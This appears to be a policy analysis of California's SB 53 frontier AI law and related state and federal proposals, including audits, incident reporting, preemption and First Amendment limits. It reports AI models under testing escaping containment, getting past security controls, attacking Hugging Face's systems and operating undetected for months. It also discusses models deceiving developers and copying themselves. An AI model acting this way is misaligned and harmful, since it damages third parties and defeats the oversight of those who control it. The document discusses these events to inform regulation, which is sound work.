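| Who is covered | Companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| What they must do | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours, withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
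| Who checks | State officials, who could ask for the full plan | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What happens if they fail | Up to $10 million, then up to $30 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

The rewritten act is still somewhat stronger than SB 53. It requires reports within 72 hours rather than 15 days, it gives one office ongoing oversight of developers, and its maximum fine triples for repeat violations.

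Newsom needed a veto, a commission and a year's delay to get roughly what Hochul got without a veto. SB 53 probably made this easier for her. By December 2025 she could point to a signed law in the state where most of the companies are based, and the companies could argue for one set of rules instead of two. This is the closest SB 53 has come to causing lock-in, since a stronger bill had already passed both houses in New York. SB 53 served as an example and did not preempt New York's law. It is hard to say how much that example mattered, because the industry had lobbied against the RAISE Act from the start and Hochul might have insisted on cuts anyway.

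### Illinois required audits

Illinois, by contrast, now requires yearly third-party audits from 2028 under SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. California's SB 1047 would have required them from 2026, and the draft of SB 53 that the Assembly committee approved in July 2025 would have required them from 2030. Illinois signed its law before the incident that turned AI safety into a crisis for California's politicians, so a transparency-first law can gain outside audits without a disaster to prompt it.

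*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws by the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Audits are compatible with that argument because an auditor can check whether a company did what it promised without the state setting a technical standard that would soon be out of date.

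The Illinois audits may also help Californians, because developers generally sell the same model in every state, as food companies did with cereal when Vermont required a label. How much the audits help will depend on what the auditors publish.

### California prepared for audits without requiring them

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that his office described as the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The headline overstates the laws' effect on frontier models. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify independent verification organisations, expert bodies that can examine AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence and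 integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyses an earlier version of the bill, describes minimum standards for audits that other state statutes require. SB 53 requires none, so neither new law obliges a frontier developer to do anything.

Neither law requires anyone to have an audit, so neither counts as growth in SB 53. But they remove one reason for leaving audits out, the shortage of standards and qualified evaluators. California has previously used a register, its list of data brokers, as the basis for a stronger rule.

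In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to complete its preliminary work on the auditors' register. In October, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that legislators who want mandatory audits were still learning what evaluators do and how the job can go wrong.

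### An incident that SB 53 did not clearly cover

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's page introducing AB 1, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), says it is unclear whether the attack qualified. The doubt comes from the four-part definition of a critical safety incident, which MultiState lists in *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*.

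| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | Did the July incident fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury | No, as nobody was reported hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No, as the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | No, for lack of an injury |
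| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Arguable |

Only the fourth part is open to dispute. It applies only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not deception, so the exclusion may not apply. But a model that gets past a security control has not necessarily deceived the people who set it up, so a company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

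The models were still inside the company, but that was a smaller obstacle. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires a developer's report to state whether the incident involved internal use, so legislators expected some incidents to involve it. It is less certain that a model still in training is covered, because the definition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations.

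Legislators had foreseen this kind of event. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law requires companies to plan for such an attack but to report one only after very serious harm, so the state does not hear about the near misses it could learn most from. A federal bill from the same month, *The Frontier Act* (2026), would count any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was injured.

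### What OpenAI asked for

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to do so. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

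OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, but not a model that escaped its test environment and damaged only the developer's own systems, or one that reached the internet and copied itself without taking anybody's data. Those events might be better warnings of a catastrophe than a data theft, because they show directly that a company can't contain its model.

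The request fits Fung and colleagues' account of why companies come to support stricter disclosure. OpenAI had already told the public about its worst incident, so it had little to lose from a rule that forced rivals to be equally open. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days. But companies in trouble also propose modest rules to head off tougher ones, and the narrow definition fits that motive too.

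### The first year in practice

SB 53 requires companies to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves, and an early dispute showed how hard it can be to tell whether they have. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had followed the intended meaning. Under SB 53, a court would rule on the dispute only if the Attorney General brought a case. The law gives no independent evaluator the job of checking whether a company has followed its framework.

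The July incident raised a more serious version of the same question. If a company has promised to contain the models it tests and one escapes, it may have broken its framework, even if it has no duty to report the escape. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework after the incident, as SB 53 allows.

Only Attorney General Rob Bonta can seek fines under SB 53. White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that Bonta has sued OpenAI for failing to secure and monitor its models, and that his office is still monitoring compliance with the act. The article White links to for those claims is about a subpoena, so Bonta may not have sued yet. White presents the action against OpenAI as separate from the monitoring, which suggests that Bonta is relying mainly on older laws.

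There is little official evidence about SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, because the yearly state reports it requires do not begin until about 1 January 2027. The act also requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks they find in their own use of their models. Officials may have learned a good deal from these summaries that the public has not seen.

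In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the law. Governments that act too soon may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this "evidence dilemma" by making companies disclose how they manage risk and letting officials check, so that later policies rest on better information.

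Ten months after the law took effect, they still treat some basic questions as unanswered, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also say that California needs to build up independent evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

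Singer also helped lead the writing of the 2025 report that SB 53 drew on, and one of that group's chairs, Cuéllar, is a co-author of the new one. He has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. Their defence of the law's basic design therefore deserves a little less weight than their list of its gaps, because their earlier work and new employers gave them little reason to point out gaps.

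### Newsom returned to ideas he had vetoed

On 18 September 2026, almost two years after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom ordered state agencies to study stronger rules. They were to consider whether the state should make large developers host outside evaluators in their laboratories, have their safety documents independently verified, and build a "kill switch" that outsiders would keep testing. They were also to consider how to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) notes that the vetoed bill had included some of these measures, among them the switch, and attributes the change to public alarm. Besides the escapes, an Anthropic researcher had resigned that month, warning that the technology could kill everyone, and several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive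 for slower development.

The agencies answered within two months, with advice from four experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. According to a release from the governor's office, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they recommended that:

- the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards;
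- independent testers should check models during training, development and deployment;
- companies should have verified plans for shutting a model down, and the state should be able to order a shutdown in an emergency;
- the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement.

The 2025 working group proposed transparency backed by outside verification, whereas the new report recommends binding requirements. The agencies asked different people a narrower question, how feasible and effective certain stronger rules would be, so the change was not simply a reversal of expert opinion. Newsom was also leaving office in January 2027 and would not have to defend the resulting law against the industry. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January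 Action* (2026).

### What AB 1 would add to SB 53

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. Legislators may change the bill a great deal before they vote. Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly committee that tried to add audits to SB 53 in July 2025. Secure AI Project and Encode, which both sponsored SB 53, are sponsoring AB 1.

The bill would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like those over the summer. Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour instead of 24 if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one.

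Large developers would have to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts whom the state assigns to work inside the company. The US nuclear regulator similarly stations its own inspectors at each plant. This avoids a weakness of ordinary audits, in which the company chooses and pays the auditor. But evaluators who spend years with the same engineers may come to see things as they do, and giving more people access to a frontier model raises the risk of leaks.

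AB 1 would also cover more companies. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who supports the bill, reports in *RTFB* that it would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's. Companies would count as large if they spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever their revenue. A laboratory that spent $600 million a year on developing models but had no revenue would be exempt from the fuller duties under SB 53 but not under AB 1.

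| Point | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models over 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Models over 10²⁵ operations; fuller duties above $100 million in yearly frontier research spending |
| What they must do | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | Also assess risks before internal use; report incidents within 24 hours |
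| Who checks | Attorney General, after the fact | Also evaluators whom the state assigns |
| What happens if they fail | Fines of up to $1 million | Penalties, with emergency orders for dangerous incidents |

AB 1 begins with more support than SB 1047 had. The Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author, Bonta is a co-sponsor, and Mowshowitz quotes several OpenAI employees who favour it, though they don't speak for the company. More radical bills may make AB 1 look moderate. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that companies use to automate AI research, and SB 11 would temporarily stop all frontier development. Becerra may then face a choice like the one Newsom had between two chatbot bills in 2025.

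SB 53 lost its audits in the last weeks before the vote, and AB 1 could lose its evaluators in the same way.

### AB 1 and the vetoed bill

SB 1047 and AB 1 both rely on outside checks, fast incident reports and some means of stopping a dangerous model, but they assign the work differently.

| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | AB 1, introduced in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
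| Spending threshold | $100 million in computing for one model | $100 million a year on frontier research, for the strongest duties |
| Risk assessment | Before any use beyond training and evaluation | Before internal use and before release |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026, by an auditor the developer hires | Evaluators assigned by the state |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at risk |
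| Stopping a model | Developer must be able to shut it down | State can issue emergency orders |
| Self-improving AI | Not named | Treated as a catastrophic risk |
| State body | Board of Frontier Models | Office of Emergency Services and a new preparedness centre |

AB 1 is stricter than SB 1047 on coverage, reporting and outside checks, but SB 1047 was stricter on release because it would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 includes no such ban, and no duty for companies that rent out computing power. SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General recover damages, whereas in 2026 legislators put developers' liability in a separate bill.

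AB 1 depends less on an agreed measure of unreasonable risk than SB 1047's ban on release did. Evaluators can report what they find without proving that a model is too dangerous to sell, and an emergency order responds to something that has already gone wrong. But officials would still have to judge quickly whether an incident justified an order that might cost a company millions of dollars a day.

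### Would SB 1047 have covered the July incident?

OpenAI would probably have had to report the July incident under SB 1047. The bill's duties began before training, so they covered an unreleased model if it was large and expensive enough, as a leading OpenAI model in 2026 almost certainly was. Reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls, even if no one was injured.

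Under SB 1047, each kind of incident had to demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that this one did not. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure like a power grid, and the damage was far below the $500 million that the bill set for attacks on such infrastructure. But when a model defeats the controls meant to isolate it and attacks a company it was not told to attack, that is strong evidence that it could do worse. A developer that did not report the incident would have taken a considerable legal risk.

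SB 1047 is much less likely to have prevented the attack. Its ban on using a dangerous model did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its models. Its security duties mostly addressed outsiders stealing or misusing a model, not a model breaking out. The yearly audits would have begun in 2026, so the first auditor might not have finished by July. The 72-hour reporting period would have started only when the company learned of the incident, and according to Newsom's order, some agents had worked undetected for months.

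AB 1 has a similar gap. A company learns what a model can do by testing it, so an assessment done before internal use but after testing would come too late to prevent an escape during the tests. Embedded evaluators could help more, because they would be present during the tests and could object to weak containment.

### A first step or two lost years

Defenders of SB 53 can argue that the narrow law is doing what its designers intended. AB 1 amends SB 53 instead of starting again, so it can use the existing frameworks, reporting channel and definitions. Evaluators will be able to check a company against its published plan. The July incident also exposed a specific fault, the requirement of death or injury, which legislators can correct in a few lines. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" and say it should not be the last.

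The problem with this account is that companies disclosed the escapes voluntarily, as Bauer-Kahan points out, and SB 53 did not clearly oblige them to. If California had passed nothing in 2025, the models would still have broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably still have admitted it, and the public would have been just as alarmed. The incident created the demand for a response, which SB 53 made easier to draft. Similarly, a crisis over car rollovers did more than the safety ratings to bring about a binding standard.

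Wiener now says that Newsom should have chosen the original bill, Pho reports. The day after SB 53 was signed, Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, described it as a law that gave up safety and liability provisions under industry pressure. The delay may exceed two years. SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025. If the Legislature passes AB 1 in the ordinary way in 2027, it will take effect in January 2028, although a two-thirds majority could bring it into force immediately.

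The veto caused most of that delay, not SB 53, and even the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would not have required audits until 2030. There is also no sign that SB 53 made California's legislators less willing to act. They introduced a much stronger bill eleven months after it took effect, sooner than in any of the older cases except California's privacy law.

The better evidence that the narrow law did harm comes from New York. As passed, the RAISE Act would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it, which would have been by the spring of 2026. Like SB 1047, it counted a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour as a reportable incident if the behaviour showed a greater risk of critical harm. Reports were due within 72 hours. New York officials might therefore have had a legal right to hear about the July attack. Instead, Hochul adopted a version that was modelled on California's law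 and would not take effect until 2027.

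## Could Congress or the courts stop state AI laws from growing?

AB 1 would make SB 53 much stronger, but only if federal law lets California enforce it. Congress could override state rules on frontier AI, and several members have drafted bills that would. Judges could also strike down parts of the state laws, because the First Amendment limits what a government can make a company say.

### From a bare ban to a bargain

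In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The moratorium would have blocked state regulation of AI models without replacing it with federal safety rules. The main 2026 proposals offer federal duties in exchange for limits on the states, much like the bargains over cigarettes in 1965 and genetically modified food in 2016.

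Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first of these bargains, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and preempt a California law on disclosing training data. The text does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules, but not their own states' versions.

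The draft's federal duties went well beyond SB 53. Each large developer would have had to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to check it within a year and then every six months. Developers would also have had to report critical safety incidents even when nobody was hurt. But the draft kept California's 15-day deadline for most reports, so New York and Illinois would have had more frequent checks but lost their 72-hour reporting rule.

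Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act. They had narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments, according to a Trahan press release carried by Capitol Releases. The new clause covers outside audits, incident reports, and what developers disclose about catastrophic risk. California's training-data law would probably survive, since it isn't about catastrophic risk. But the revised bill drops the three-year limit, so the preemption could last indefinitely.

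The FRONTIER Act would sort companies by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. One with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed organisation to judge continuously whether its precautions were adequate. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days.

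SB 53 does not set minimum standards, require audits or authorize suspensions. Its fines are also probably lower, because the FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act, and up to $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated the delay as one violation. The Future of Privacy Forum, commenting on the same daily formula in the June draft, warns that the state laws don't clearly say how to count a continuing violation.

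The Senate plan is more ambitious, but nobody has published its text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would owe a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. A duty of care and a ban on unsafe releases were the central requirements of SB 1047, so the federal law replacing state rules could contain most of what Newsom vetoed.

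In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic, which had backed SB 53 a year earlier, said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

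On 19 November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, the plan that leaves the most to the states. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards.

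| Proposal, 2026 | Effect on state laws | Floor or ceiling | Do its duties exceed SB 53's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Blocks rules on developing models for three years | Temporary ceiling | Yes: licensed checks every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July bill | Blocks new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Ceiling with no end date | Yes: federal standards, audits, emergency orders |
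| Senate draft, September | Overrides state AI laws, to an extent not yet public | Ceiling | Yes: duty of care, power to block releases |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Overrides some state laws; wording under revision | Partial ceiling | Probably: evaluators, blocking through a court |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline | Lets states go further | Floor | Probably: outside checks, emergency power |

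### How far the FRONTIER Act would reach

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the only one of these with a formally introduced text, would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three listed subjects. "New" might mean any duty created after the federal act, in which case SB 53 would survive, or any duty that the federal act does not already impose. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, which suggests that the sponsors want to displace existing laws too. If a court preferred the first reading, California would have a strong reason to pass AB 1 before Congress acted.

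Developers would have at least a year from enactment to publish their federal frameworks and complete the first audit, but the preemption section has no delayed start date. States might therefore lose the power to enforce their rules before any federal ones applied, as Vermont did with its food labeling law.

The clause also does not mention a duty of care, a ban on releasing dangerous models or a state order to shut one down. As worded, California might lose the reporting rules that Newsom signed but still be free to pass the ban that he vetoed. The clause would probably preempt AB 1's embedded evaluators and 24-hour reports, but might not preempt that bill's emergency orders. The sponsors probably did not intend this. Another part of the section protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose nothing on developers' training or release of models, and a court might infer that Congress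 meant to keep states out of those matters too.

Smaller developers could escape both federal and state regulation. The act lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for coverage but never lower them, even though companies learn every year to train capable models with less computing. AB 1 would reach models trained with a tenth of the federal minimum. States could argue that they may still require risk disclosures and audits for those models, because the act defines catastrophic risk as something that comes from a frontier model. That argument would be harder to make for incident reports, where the clause refers to any AI model. A company below the federal threshold might therefore have no duty to tell any government that it had lost control of a model.

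### The White House and the election

The executive branch has moved against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states on the list. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes a March 2026 framework in which the White House told Congress what it wanted in a national law, as part of a strategy to preempt state regulation.

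An executive order can't override a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that the Constitution or an existing federal law already does. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling made one of its possible arguments harder to win. Pork producers had claimed that California interfered with trade between states by banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, since nearly all of the pigs lived in other states. The Court rejected the claim. By similar reasoning, a state can probably set some conditions on AI models that companies sell to its residents.

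Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Any bill that has not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, expires, and Cruz will lose the committee chair that let him decide which AI bills moved. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith forecast in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the patchwork of state AI laws will continue, though the new Congress could also produce a federal standard.

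The result makes a weak federal ceiling less likely but does not rule out a strong one. Trahan, Klobuchar and two other sponsors of the FRONTIER Act are Democrats. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president whose officials favour preemption. Republicans are also divided. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A law that could pass would probably combine stricter duties than SB 53's with some limit on the states. If none passes, the states remain free to act, at least until a court rules otherwise.

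### When a required report becomes compelled speech

American courts treat an order to speak as a restriction on free speech, but the test they apply depends on what must be said. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, a government may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. Most labels and warnings pass. If a rule instead makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject, a court may apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. Few laws pass that test, so the survival of a law requiring safety reports could depend largely on whether courts see the reports as factual disclosures or as opinions.

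Congress ran into this problem with conflict minerals. In 2010 it told the Securities and Exchange Commission to make companies investigate whether their tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold had funded the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies that could not rule it out had to report that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". Manufacturers sued, and in 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the required phrase, holding that it made a company "confess blood on its hands". The court reconsidered the case and reached the same result in 2015.

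Companies still had to investigate their suppliers and file a report. But SEC staff then told them they needed an outside audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free, which few had any reason to do. Although the court had objected to only one phrase, most of the independent checking ended.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a 2022 California law that required large social media platforms to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such posts. A trial judge let the law stand under the lenient test. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed. It held that the reports went beyond disclosing existing policies, because platforms had to restate those policies in the state's terms and so take positions on contested political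 questions. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those reporting requirements. The requirement that platforms publish their terms of service remained.

By contrast, the challenge to California's training-data law has not succeeded so far. The law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to post a general summary of the data they used to train a model. xAI sued days before it took effect, arguing that the summaries would compel it to speak and take its trade secrets without payment. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. This is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, so it counts for less than the two appeals decisions.

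### What the cases mean for SB 53

Incident notices are safer from legal challenge than the other duties in the state AI laws. A report that a model left its test environment on a certain date and entered another company's servers states facts about the developer's own product, much like a data-breach notice. Companies could still dispute labels such as "loss of control", which they might regard as an accusation. Legislators can reduce that risk by requiring companies to report only what happened and letting officials characterise it.

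Audits are also fairly safe, because letting an inspector see records is mainly conduct rather than speech. Requiring a company to publish the findings is more open to challenge. The FRONTIER Act would make a company publish a summary of its auditor's findings, and a developer might object to announcing on its own website that its precautions were inadequate, as manufacturers objected to the conflict-minerals phrase. A state could avoid the problem by publishing the auditor's report itself.

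Safety frameworks and risk assessments are the most vulnerable to legal challenge because they require judgments on which experts publicly disagree, such as whether a model could contribute to 50 deaths. A few weeks before the X Corp. decision, the Ninth Circuit also blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess how their products might harm children, partly because it forced them to give opinions on a contested subject. Those assessments were not meant for publication, so keeping SB 53's summaries confidential would not by itself protect them.

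California can reply that an AI developer assesses what its own product can do, as a drug company does, while the platforms and online businesses had to judge the effects of other people's speech. SB 53 also lets each developer describe its approach in its own words and remove trade secrets from what it publishes. The Supreme Court struck down notices that California had required of pregnancy centres in 2018, but said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. These arguments would probably save most of SB 53, though a court could accept them for the test results and reject them for the more speculative assessments.

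Transparency-first laws are therefore more open to First Amendment challenges than most binding requirements. A duty to isolate a model during tests or to be able to shut it down regulates what a company does, so the First Amendment is a much smaller obstacle, although developers might argue that a ban on publishing a model's weights restricts speech. Legislators who chose disclosure because it was easier to pass may have made their laws easier to challenge in court.

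### The case for one rule and the case for many

Obernolte and Trahan argue in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government) that the risks of AI cross state lines. Another sponsor, Scott Peters, warns of a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Much of the industry agrees, and so does Public Knowledge, a consumer group that supports the FRONTIER Act. The federal government also has resources no state can match, including intelligence agencies that know what foreign governments are trying to steal. The June draft would have raised the budget of the federal centre that tests AI models from $15 million to $100 million a year.

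Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group also objects, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

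The patchwork of state laws is still small. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. A developer that reports emergencies within 24 hours and all other incidents within 72 will meet most of the deadlines in the three states. The objection to a patchwork will be stronger if AB 1 puts state evaluators inside laboratories and other states want to send their own.

The better argument for letting states pass their own AI laws is that Congress can learn from the results. Singer and colleagues argue that California's experience can give Congress evidence for a federal policy. The Illinois audits will provide a different kind of evidence, and a federal ceiling on state rules would end such comparisons. Supporters of a single national rule can reply that states have mostly copied one another, and that a mistake in a California law already affects the whole country because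 companies sell the same models everywhere.

### Which outcomes would be lock-in

If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, most Americans would gain, because few states have any law on frontier AI. Regulation would grow through federal law instead, with audits and emergency orders that SB 53 lacks. But the act could also cause lock-in in California. If AB 1 had the votes to pass and the federal act blocked it, the state would lose the bill's embedded evaluators and faster reports. If the Legislature had already dropped those provisions, as it dropped the audits in 2025, the federal act would make no difference on those points.

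The Senate plan could revive the duty of care that California's governor vetoed in 2024 and extend it to every state. That would expand regulation even if states could not pass stricter laws, provided that the government could block a release without having to meet the kind of burden that defeated EPA's asbestos ban. A federal minimum such as the SAFE AI Act could freeze regulation at that level only if states lost interest in going further.

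States would be most clearly locked out of regulating AI if Congress barred them from going beyond federal rules and courts later struck those rules down. Federal disclosure rules face the same First Amendment limits as state ones, and judges could strike down the reporting requirements but leave the preemption clause in place. Something close to this has happened with cigarettes, where lawsuits have blocked the federal picture warnings but states still can't require their own. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that ends preemption on any subject where a court suspends the federal duty.

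A First Amendment ruling against SB 53 alone would narrow the law but would not permanently limit state regulation. Legislators could respond with rules on conduct, which are stronger.

So far the prospect of preemption does not seem to have held states back. Illinois enacted its audit law a month after Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have overridden it, and Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 while the FRONTIER Act was before Congress.
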